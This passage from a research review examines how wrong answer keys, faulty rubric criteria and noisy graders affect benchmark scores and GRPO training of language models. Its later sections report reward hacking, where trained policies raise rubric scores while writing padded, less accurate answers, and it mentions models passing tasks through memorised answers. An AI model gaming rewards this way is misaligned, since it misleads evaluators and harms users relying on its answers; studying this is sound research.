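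On SWE-bench Pro, the best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they pass at least 28% of those the agents counted as broken and at least 42% of those the engineers did. One reason is that some tests accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the agents' figure. An audit of only the failures would miss most of these tasks, because the flaw helps models pass.

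On SWE-bench Verified, models sometimes pass because they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had judged nearly impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly require. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The models OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

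If the model scoring 80.9% also passed 31 of the 82 flawed problems, the other 51 would account for about 53% of its failures, down from the 86% calculated above. The share of failures that come from flawed problems therefore depends heavily on how often the model satisfies a faulty check, the rate q in the simplified rubric.

Image classifiers often reproduce wrong labels too. The median classifier in Guo's main group predicted the wrong label for 47% of the mislabeled images, perhaps because it had learned from training labels with similar mistakes. Correcting the word-sense labels removed 35% to 46% of the three leading language models' errors, but only 4% of those made by ConSeC, a specialized system from 2021. SANDWiCH, another specialized system, did worse on the corrected labels than the old ones. Philippov and colleagues conclude that the specialized systems still share many errors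 with the labels.

These rates are higher than the q of 0.3 in the simplified rubric, but most of them measure how often a model satisfies flawed checks across different items, so they don't show whether its answers to the same prompt differ.

### Sound items that strong models still miss

Strong models also fail items that have no known flaw. OpenAI's engineers found no serious flaw in 56 of the 138 often-failed problems in SWE-bench Verified. After the physics corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed at least three of four attempts on 45 questions across the six benchmarks, 19 of them in HLE-Physics.

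Ansari and colleagues looked for patterns in these 45 questions. Sometimes the model answers a slightly different question. In one case it correctly calculated three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it reported the sum of their reciprocals instead of their sum. It also overlooks special cases that the question allows. For example, it accepted a claim that a material is superconducting, although the question permits a setting in which electrons can't move between sites. It also uses correct results where they don't apply. For a projectile that explodes in flight, it applied a rule about the center of mass to the fragments' landing points, although the fragments can land at different times.

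These failures come more from carelessness than from lack of knowledge, and experts could write rubric criteria that reward avoiding them. Ansari and colleagues also gave open problems in theoretical physics to the kind of AI agents that had succeeded on mathematical conjectures, and the agents have not fully solved any. At least in physics, then, experts can still find sound tasks that a strong model usually fails. As the earlier arithmetic showed, adding a few demands like these to a rubric would considerably reduce the faulty criteria's share of the reward variance.

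Guo found 5,735 images that at least 50 of 66 classifiers got wrong. According to both relabelings of ImageNet, 444 of these images show only the object in their label. Guo then tested 36 other models that had not been used to select the images. They correctly classified 44% of the 444 images, compared with 79% of the whole validation set, so correctly labeled images can still be hard.

Selecting the items that models fail does not always increase the proportion of wrong labels or disputed answers. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, from which people then picked clear images of a single object. An annotator whom Guo recruited judged 10% of the labels in a sample wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. In AdVQA, a set of image questions that had fooled a model, 10.5% of the answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in a similar unselected set. Guo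 suggests that this is because AdVQA's creators had discarded questions that annotators considered invalid.

### Scores and rankings after correction

Corrections usually raise scores, but part of the increase can come from how researchers make them. GPT-5.6-Sol's average score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues excluded 86 questions judged defective. They had looked for defects only among the questions the model always failed, not among those where the grader had accepted its answers. If the excluded questions had all scored zero, removing them alone would have raised the average to 82%. The increase therefore depends entirely on whether the reviewers were right about those 86 questions.

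Of the three expert-written physics benchmarks, CritPt had the largest increase, from 32.3% to 87.5%. The official solutions are not public, so specialists solved 56 of the 70 challenges themselves and compared GPT-5.6-Sol's answers with theirs. They were allowed to use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. The model's answers matched theirs in 82.6% of attempts before they had repaired any of the questions, so most of the increase must come from a difference between the official grading and the specialists' solutions. Ansari and colleagues suspect the official grader, but without the official answers they can't rule out errors in the key. In a separate correction of CritPt, Anthropic's own experts changed 31 of the problem statements, and its model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected version.

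Guo's comparison of two scoring methods shows how much the method matters. Lenient scoring, which accepts either the original label or any object the relabelers found in the image, raises the best model's score on the ImageNet half of ImageNet-Hard from 62.5% to 70.5%. Strict scoring accepts only the objects the relabelers found. On the images that contain such an object, it raises the same model's score from 64.3% to 65.3%, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. Strict scoring turned 26% of the model's errors into successes, but it also turned 13% of its successes into errors, because the model had received credit for naming objects that were not there. The two changes nearly canceled out because the model had more successes than errors to begin with.

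Rankings change less than scores. With strict scoring, the ten best models on that half of ImageNet-Hard moved by at most two places. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator Backlist, relays Epoch AI's finding that scores rose and the order stayed broadly similar. Ansari and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the same order after correction on each of the three expert-written physics benchmarks. On PHYBench, however, where the grader had rejected many correct formulas, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of the three models to first.

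Correcting the word-sense labels changes which system ranks first. With the original labels, SANDWiCH leads with 86.6%, ahead of all the language models. After the first round of corrections, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads with 92.1%, and after the second, GPT-5.5 leads with 95.6%. GPT-5.5's 0.4-point lead over Claude Fable 5 is within the margin of error. Philippov and colleagues warn that their method favors language models, because the lexicographers could change a label only where GPT-5.5 had objected to it. But Claude Fable 5 came out after this selection and still gained 3.3 points, so the corrections do not merely reward agreement with GPT-5.5.

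For some of the remaining errors, it is unclear whether the model or the reference answer is wrong. The three lexicographers' chance-corrected agreement on the items they reviewed was only 0.54, close to the 0.51 for the two Japanese physicians who graded answers. When Philippov and colleagues merged senses that differ only slightly, GPT-5.5's score rose to 98.7%. Most of its remaining errors therefore involve distinctions that experts also struggle to make, so they resemble contested criteria.

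### From an answer key to a rubric

A benchmark question with an answer key has one place for an error, but any criterion in a rubric can be faulty. If 3% of criteria are faulty and the faults are independent, a HealthBench rubric with the median 11 criteria has a 28% chance of containing at least one. For 42% of such rubrics to contain a fault, the same share as FrontierMath problems, only about 5% of criteria would have to be faulty. The benchmark error rates of 16% to 60% are per question and the 2% to 10% estimated for medical criteria is per criterion, so the two are closer than they look.

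When an answer key is wrong, the model loses credit for the whole item, whereas a faulty rubric criterion usually affects only a small part of the score. A single error therefore matters less in a rubric-based evaluation. This benefit can disappear in GRPO training, where dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges a small score difference if the answers are otherwise tied.

A good model is also less likely to match a wrong key by accident than to satisfy a faulty criterion. No competent physicist would arrive at −√2 for the question about the stars' angles, so a strong model's attempts are all marked wrong, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the question under GRPO. Answers to a medical question are longer and more varied, so some may happen to mention an outdated threshold, and the faulty criterion then gives them credit that the others don't get.

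Experts can usually settle a physics question by deriving the answer, but they may never agree on whether a doctor should give a crisis-line number in the first sentence. An audit of missed rubric criteria would therefore probably leave more cases unresolved than the physics audit did, and reviewers would have to report contested criteria separately from faulty ones.

The physics results also show how much the two versions of the claim can differ. Before the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol attempted each of the 202 HLE-Physics questions four times, and 426 of the 808 attempts failed. Of these, 356 were on the 89 questions it never solved, and 70 were on questions it solved at least once. After the reviewers excluded the defective questions, 99 of 464 attempts failed, 40 on questions it never solved and 59 on questions it solved at least once.

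Removing the defective questions thus eliminated most of the failures but little of the variation between attempts at the same question, which GRPO learns from. This is partly because the reviewers saw only questions on which every attempt in a separate run had failed. They did not review the questions that the model solved on only some attempts, so nobody knows how many of the 59 failures on those questions also come from a bad question or a wrong reference answer.

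## Controlled experiments on training with wrong labels

Auditing a benchmark can reveal wrong answers, but not what a policy would learn from them. To measure that, researchers deliberately corrupt rewards, mostly in mathematics and programming, where they know which answers are right, and then test the trained policy against the correct answers. The results look contradictory. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, conclude that wrong training data does serious harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that a policy performed only slightly worse when a fifth of its feedback was reversed.

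### Wrong answers that stay the same

Zhu and Kang used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model for mathematics, on problems whose reference answers were all wrong. The wrong answers were mistakes the same model had made earlier. They were from a previous paper, *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that training on them came within 5% of training on correct answers.

Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Either the problem had several valid answers and the dataset listed only one, or the checking software failed to recognize an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, removed the 16.4% of items whose supposedly wrong answer matched one, and kept 12,769 problems. They found no right answers in a final sample of 100.

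A policy trained on only wrong answers did 9.0% worse on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded for putting any final answer in a box. The drop in performance across the benchmarks grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were.

This was not visible in the reward. During training, the policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on correct ones, because it already tended to give them. Training made these answers more frequent, and the policy explored fewer alternatives. When Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts per problem, the policy solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model. A rising reward therefore does not show that a policy is improving if the rewarded errors are ones it already makes.

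Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers. Accuracy fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model. The policy should rarely match such labels, but it can sometimes guess a small number by luck. If only one answer in a group of 16 is rewarded, dividing by the standard deviation gives it a score of +3.87. Arbitrary rewards this large may explain the drop in accuracy, but they did not test this.

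They then asked whether a different algorithm could repair the damage. With half of the reference answers wrong, they compared plain GRPO with five altered versions:

- Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation.
- TIS, which corrects for differences between the policy that wrote the answers and the one being updated.
- DAPO, which skips groups whose answers all earn the same reward.
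- SAPO, which limits each update according to the answer's score.
- PGFC, which uses the known error rate to adjust the update.

None of the methods beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO with correct answers. This is not surprising for fixed errors, because each method changes how strongly the policy follows the reward but cannot identify which half of the answers is wrong.

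Human mistakes had a similar effect. BIRD is a dataset of database queries that people wrote to answer plain-English questions. Two of the researchers reviewed 600 of its training items, one proposing corrections and the other checking them, and corrected 372 (62%). The team trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original items and on the corrected ones, then tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower after training on the original items. Like errors in a rubric, these errors come from people and stay the same throughout training, but they are far more common than the 2% to 10% estimated for medical criteria.

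### Errors drawn afresh each time

Plesner and colleagues trained a policy on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with three tests each. The reward is the share of tests that a program passes, so the tests serve as rubric criteria. The researchers flipped test results from pass to fail and from fail to pass at a chosen rate. They drew new flips each time a problem came up in training, and they evaluated the policy with correct results.

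Their main experiment flipped the results for all 16 answers in a group together. Qwen3 8B, another small open model, scored 0.49 before training and about 0.89 after training with correct results. With flip rates of up to 20%, it ended within one percentage point of that, and at 30% it lost about two points. Its best score during training was 8 points lower at 40% and 30 points lower at 50%. The smallest differences are within the uncertainty, since there were only 90 validation problems and a few runs per rate. At 20%, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

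The policy can tolerate these flips because the average push on it still points in the right direction when fewer than half the groups are flipped. Flipping a whole group changes every reward r into 1 − r, which reverses the sign of every standardized score and leaves its size unchanged. If this happens with probability f, the average push is (1 − 2f) times the correct one, or 60% at a flip rate of 20%, 20% at 40%, and zero at 50%. This calculation is approximate because training limits the size of each update, and because the researchers never flipped the penalty for failing to produce a code block, which left some information in the rewards even at 50%.

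They also compared four ways of distributing the errors, each at a rate of 10%. The table gives the best score each of two models reached.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test, for every answer in the group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Each test result on its own | 0.854 | 0.875 |

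Errors that affected single answers did more damage than errors shared by the group, although many of these figures come from only one or two runs. For example, if two of four answers are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the standardized scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the grader wrongly fails the second answer, the scores become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the second right answer gets the same score as the two wrong ones.

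The difference is greatest when the policy is good. If all 16 answers in a group are right, correct rewards are tied and the policy learns nothing from the group. Flipping the whole group gives every answer zero, so the rewards are still tied. If verdicts are instead flipped individually at a 10% rate, 81% of such groups contain at least one wrongly failed answer, and these errors alone cause an update. When exactly one answer is wrongly failed, its score is −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26.

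Plesner and colleagues warn that their flips do not represent a verifier with persistent blind spots. They came closer to one in two further runs, where a language model acted as the judge and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell to 0.652 while the reward from the judge rose. Both judges approved more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one approved more incorrect ones. With one run per judge, the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's error rate from the effect of its errors being systematic.

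In a small check on graduate-level science questions, the policy's best score was almost the same with correct rewards (0.600) as with rewards flipped for 30% of the groups (0.603). But training had raised the score by only six points, and there was only one run per setting.

### When learning turns into unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a threshold for how much error a policy can tolerate. They consider a single prompt and sort the policy's answers into good and bad ones. The grader wrongly accepts a bad answer with probability FP (the false-positive rate) and wrongly rejects a good one with probability FN (the false-negative rate). A good answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − FN, and a bad answer with probability FP. The difference between the two is

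J = 1 − FP − FN.

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often, and −1 for one that is always wrong. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards, good answers lead bad ones by J/σ on average. If b is the share of bad answers, the simplest version of the theory gives

rate of change of b = −η × (J/σ) × b²(1 − b)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and errors by the grader only make this slower. If J is negative, they take over. At zero, the policy drifts without learning anything. This is the "rate, not fate" result, and it assumes that the errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad.

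To test it, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with tests, reversing each verdict independently at chosen rates. They then measured how many of 594 new problems the model solved at the first attempt. Each row below is an average of five runs. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
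| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The threshold appears where the theory predicts. With J = 0.7, the policy gained 73% as much as with perfect verdicts, which also fits the theory. But J alone does not explain two of the results. Accepting 70% of the bad programs did more harm than rejecting 70% of the good ones, although J is 0.3 in both cases. And at J = −0.1 the policy lost nearly all its ability, although the formula predicts a drift only a third as strong as at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that weaker policies wrote longer answers, which the training software cut off and marked as failures, lowering the true J further.

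The experiment can't confirm that noise leaves the final result unchanged, because after 1,410 steps every policy trained with noisy verdicts was worse than the one trained with perfect verdicts. Rad and colleagues leave open where longer training would end. In theory, noise can also change the final result with some training methods. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for moving away from a reference model. With that penalty, training settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference, and a smaller J weakens the push. Noise then lowers the policy's final performance as well as slowing its training.

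### Errors that the policy can and can't produce

Some wrong reference answers only waste the prompt because the policy never gives them, like the −√2 in the physics question described earlier. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these labels "inactive". They call a wrong label "active" if the policy sometimes produces it, so that training reinforces the error.

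They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been instruction-tuned, on 800 mathematics problems. For inactive labels, they inserted strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they used wrong answers that the model had just given, so these labels changed as the model did. The table shows the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 24.8%.

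| Share of wrong labels | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | 44.5% | 38.7% | 36.1% | 36.8% | 36.2% |
| Active | 38.2% | 37.0% | 35.5% | 35.0% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, the policy improved by 11 points even though only 80 of the 800 problems carried useful information. With 90% active labels, it scored lower than the untrained model. At 10%, the tested rate closest to the likely range for medical criteria, the policy scored 6 points lower with active labels than with inactive ones. An outdated treatment threshold would often be an active error, since it appears in many of the texts that language models are trained on.

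Yang, Zhu and colleagues also tracked the policy's accuracy on the mislabeled problems when half of the labels were wrong. For each problem, they compared the policy's most frequent answer with the correct one. Early in training, the policy improved on both correctly and incorrectly labeled problems. Later, it kept improving on the correctly labeled problems but fell behind on the mislabeled ones. Their explanation is that learning to reason on one problem also helps on others, and this benefit at first outweighs the effect of the wrong labels.

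They used the early phase to repair labels, replacing the original label with the policy's most frequent answer if that answer stayed the same over time and became more frequent. At a 50% rate of active errors, this raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9%. The method depends on the policy's most frequent answer being right. For a rubric, the closest equivalent would be to remove criteria that the policy's usual answer fails to meet, but that would also remove sound criteria that the policy hasn't yet learned to meet.

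### Correcting for a known error rate

If a grader's errors are random and their rates are known, its rewards can be corrected on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each observed reward r with (r − FP)/(1 − FP − FN). In its main experiment, FP was 10% and FN was 20%, so an accepted answer counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. A right answer is accepted 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong answer is accepted 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0. The correction becomes unstable when the denominator, J, is small.

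The correction only shifts and stretches the rewards, and GRPO's standardization undoes this, so Cai and colleagues insert the corrected values after that step. They also developed PGFC, which needs only the false-negative rate and which Zhu and Kang later tested. In Cai and colleagues' trials on small models, both corrections brought the policy close to one trained with perfect verdicts.

Another of their experiments used errors that repeat. The software made each decision by a fixed calculation on the problem and the text of the answer, so identical answers to the same problem always got the same verdict. It accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the answer's format, such as whether the result was a decimal. J was 0.75 for formats with the 5% rejection rate and 0.35 for those with the 45% rate, both well above zero. Yet the uncorrected policy's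 score on six mathematics benchmarks fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the corrected versions reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

A positive J therefore did not guarantee learning here. The experiment does not show which feature of the errors was responsible. The corrected runs also skip the usual standardization, so some of their advantage may come from that change rather than the correction.

Cai and colleagues also trained four models with real graders, whose mistakes they had not planned. The figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

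| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Checker with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 43.1% |

Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected form, while language-model judges also accept wrong answers that look convincing. Training with the judge gave worse results for all four models, and the Llama model ended below its starting point. This agrees with Rad and colleagues' finding that false positives do more damage than false negatives. For the last column, a second grader rechecked a sample of the rejected answers, and the researchers used the result to estimate PGFC's false-negative rate.

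PGFC helped in these experiments but not in those of Zhu and Kang, who tested a different kind of error. They gave PGFC the exact share of wrong labels, but this share does not show which labels are wrong. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the grader rejects every right answer to that problem, whatever the average error rate across problems.

### Why the results differ

Most of the disagreement is explained by whether errors are redrawn each time the policy meets a problem or fixed for each problem. In the runs by Plesner and colleagues, the policy met each of the 374 training problems about 33 times. At a flip rate of 20%, the signal for a given problem was reversed in about 7 of these encounters and correct in the other 26. If the researchers had instead chosen 20% of the problems once and reversed them throughout, the policy would have received the wrong signal every time on about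 75 problems and the correct signal every time on the rest. The overall error rate would have been the same.

Fixed errors sometimes lower the average score less than random ones do. Zhu and Kang's policy lost a few percent when half of the reference answers were wrong, while the policy of Plesner and colleagues lost 30 points at a 50% flip rate. With fixed errors, the policy can still learn general skills from the other half of the problems, which remains completely reliable, whereas no problem is reliable when every group has an even chance of being reversed.

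A wrong reference answer also differs from a reversed verdict. If the correct answer to a problem is 12 and the reference answer is 15, a reversed grader would reward every answer except 12, while a grader with the wrong reference would reward only 15. In the terms of Rad and colleagues, FN is 1 on this problem, and FP is the share of the policy's wrong answers that happen to be 15. If that share is 30%, J is −0.3. If it is zero, J is also zero, which is the inactive case. The wrong answers that Zhu and Kang used were so harmful because they came from the model, which was likely to repeat them.

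Zhu and Kang tested their policies on new problems, so the 1.5% loss with a tenth of the labels wrong measures only a general loss of skill. It doesn't show whether the policy learned the wrong answers to the mislabeled problems. If a policy learns an error on only one question, the error won't show up on any benchmark that omits that question.

### A single faulty criterion

What follows is inferred from these results, and none of the five teams tested it directly. Suppose a criterion gives points for an outdated blood-pressure threshold, and two answers differ only in whether they give the old threshold or the current one. The criterion accepts every answer with the old threshold and rejects every answer with the current one, so FP and FN are both 1 and J = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Under Rad and colleagues' formula, the model then learns as fast as it would with a perfect grader, but in the wrong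 direction.

The other criteria in the rubric can prevent this. If the rubric also has ten sound criteria, each worth as many points as the faulty one, and answers with the current threshold tend to meet two more of them, those answers lose one criterion and gain two. The rubric still favors them, and J is positive. Once the policy meets all ten sound criteria every time, only the faulty criterion separates the answers, and J falls to −1. The error therefore reverses the reward only after the policy has improved.

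Now suppose that 3% of prompts are reversed in this way and the rest have perfect rewards. The average J is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1) = 0.94. A language model can learn the right answers to 97% of the prompts and the wrong answers to the other 3%, because it can distinguish, for example, a question about blood pressure from one about leg cramps. A developer who measured only the average J would expect training to work almost as well as with perfect rewards. That would be true if the errors were spread at random, because the policy could not predict which verdicts were wrong and would follow the majority.

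Spillover between prompts works against this. Yang, Zhu and colleagues derive a condition under which the right answer stays ahead on mislabeled problems, at least early in training. The share of wrong labels has to remain below

γC / (γC + W),

where C is the average strength of the push from correctly labeled problems, W is the average strength of the push from mislabeled ones, and γ measures how much learning on the former carries over to the latter. If C and W are equal and γ is 0.5, the limit is 33%, far above 3%.

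Both γ and C could be much smaller for a strong policy trained on rubrics. γ may be close to zero for an isolated medical fact, because learning to call an ambulance for chest pain does not teach the current blood-pressure threshold. In mathematics, by contrast, careful reasoning on one problem helps with the next. C falls because groups with tied rewards do not update the policy. If 95% of the sound prompts are tied, C is about a twentieth of W. With γ still at 0.5, the limit drops to 2.4%, and a 3% share of reversed prompts exceeds it. The condition was derived for the early phase of training, so it is only a rough guide here.

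Spillover can even help an error that many rubrics share, since learning it on one prompt makes it more likely on the others.

The closest thing to a test is an experiment in which performance on correctly labeled and mislabeled problems improved together and then diverged. This would be expected if general skills improve first and the errors specific to each problem gain influence later. But half of the labels in that experiment were wrong, and the active ones changed during training, whereas an expert's mistakes are rarer and stay the same.

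Repetition matters as well. The models trained on the database queries went through their 600 items ten times. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B described earlier, most prompts came up only once or twice, which may be too few repetitions for the policy to learn an isolated error.

In a direct test, researchers would insert known errors into a few percent of the criteria, keep those errors fixed, and train a policy that already meets nearly all the correct criteria. They would then use corrected criteria to grade the policy's answers to the affected prompts and to reworded versions of them. Comparing these grades with those for unaffected prompts would show whether the policy had learned the errors and how far they had spread.

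### How far these policies are from the top

Most of these experiments began with weak policies. Rad and colleagues' model rose from 12.8% to 20.8%, Cai and colleagues' four models started between 12.6% and 45.2%, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues' model started at 24.8%. These policies still had most of their skills to learn, so correct rewards could reinforce many improvements and outweigh many errors.

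The formula of Rad and colleagues suggests that even random errors slow learning more when few of the policy's answers are bad. Take a grader that wrongly accepts 3% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 3% of good ones, so J is again 0.94. When 40% of the policy's answers are bad, learning runs at 94% of its speed with a perfect grader. When 2% are bad, it runs at 61%, and when 1% are bad, at 48%. This is because the errors enlarge the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. Toward the end of training, each halving of the remaining share of bad answers multiplies the total number of training steps by about 1.4 with a perfect grader, but by 2 with one that sometimes rejects good answers.

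The policy of Plesner and colleagues came closest to saturation, passing about 90% of the tests. The errors in their training signal were random, so they could cancel out. In the simplified rubric described earlier, if 3% of the criteria are faulty and a policy passes 90% of the sound ones, the faulty criteria account for only 7% of the reward variance. None of these policies reached the range in which experts' mistakes could make up most of the signal.

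## What models trained on rubrics have been seen to learn

There is usually no answer key for testing a policy trained on rubrics, so researchers judge it by another standard, such as a stronger grader, criteria it did not train on, or a comparison of whole answers without a rubric. In two studies from 2026, policies scored higher on the rubrics while their answers got worse by these other standards. Both studies used automatically generated rubrics, whose main fault seems to have been what they left out.

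### Higher scores, worse answers

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the results.

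To measure grader error, the panel applied the same rubrics to the same answers, focusing on criteria that the training grader had only just begun to credit. The three panel members unanimously rejected 39% of the weak grader's new credits early in the medical run and 65% at the end. For the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, and about a third of these were giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion.

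To find flaws in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality, rated 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
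| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Grader error worsened the decline in overall quality, which was 2.26 points in medicine with the weak grader and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31. The decline that remained with the strong grader could come from the rubrics, the grader's own mistakes, or both. Each setting had only one training run.

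*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a sharper reversal, repeated over three runs. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on rubrics for medicine, science, dialogue and writing. They tested the models trained on the medical rubrics on HealthBench, using two measures. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's general criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both. It agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with each other.

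Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6% to 32.1% but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1% to 26.0%. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5% to 29.5%. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. The trained model wrote about four times as much as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and failed both general criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in a long text.

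For the other domains, the researchers used four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two language models also compared the answers without a rubric.

| Domain | Appropriateness before training | Change after training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
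|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

The reversal is clear only in medicine. In science, the trained policy's answers were more complete and less focused, and the two judges disagreed about whether the completeness was worth the length. For writing tasks, the answers improved on every measure, and the researchers could not explain why.

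### Missing criteria or wrong ones

Every criterion may be sound, and each piece of useful advice in the long reply about the fever may deserve its points. But if no criterion deducts points for making the referral hard to find, adding more useful advice always raises the score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical questions and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the answer's most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1 points by which a harmless paraphrase changed it.

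The researchers then added the missing criterion to every rubric, in a line that asked the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. After training on these rubrics, appropriateness was 34.2% instead of 26.0%, and coverage did not fall. This recovers 8 of the 28 points lost in training, so the missing criterion caused part of the damage. However, the new criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the general criteria in the test, so this result is weak evidence about other omissions. Keeping the original wording but requiring answers to meet whole groups of criteria at once recovered about as much, so adding up separate points also caused part of the damage.

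Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in their medical rubrics. About 90% of the points went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 9% to criteria about errors or unwanted content, compared with 76% and 23% in HealthBench. During training, the policy's success on the first kind of criterion rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

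If many criteria demanded false statements, a policy that met more of them would make a larger share of false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues followed 200 prompts through training and counted the claims in each answer. As the policy met more of the criteria that require a specific assertion, which carry about half of the points, it made more claims and more incorrect ones. But the share of its claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to how many of these criteria it met (a correlation of −0.008). The additional errors seem to have come from making more claims. However, this share would hardly change if only a few criteria in a hundred were false, and language models did the checking.

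In a smaller test, Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, from their generated rubrics. The policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench, the same as with the full rubrics. When they kept only the essential criteria, the score fell to 34.9%. Most of HealthBench's points reward content, so HealthBench scores may not reflect the harm from removing penalties.

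Most of the evidence therefore concerns omission. It also comes from policies that score far below the level at which wrong criteria would carry much weight, according to the earlier arithmetic. After training, the policy of Mahmoud and colleagues earned about 43% of the available points, and the smaller medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored 32% for coverage.

Omissions from a rubric may matter no less as the policy improves. A policy that meets nearly every sound criterion can still gain the last few points by writing longer answers, and nothing stops it from padding them. Expert-written rubrics are vulnerable too, since the models Dixit and Hosseini used found gaps in most of the HealthBench Professional rubrics.

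### What a policy can do with a faulty criterion

The policy does not see the rubric during training, so it cannot recognize and ignore a faulty criterion. It can earn that criterion's points in several ways.

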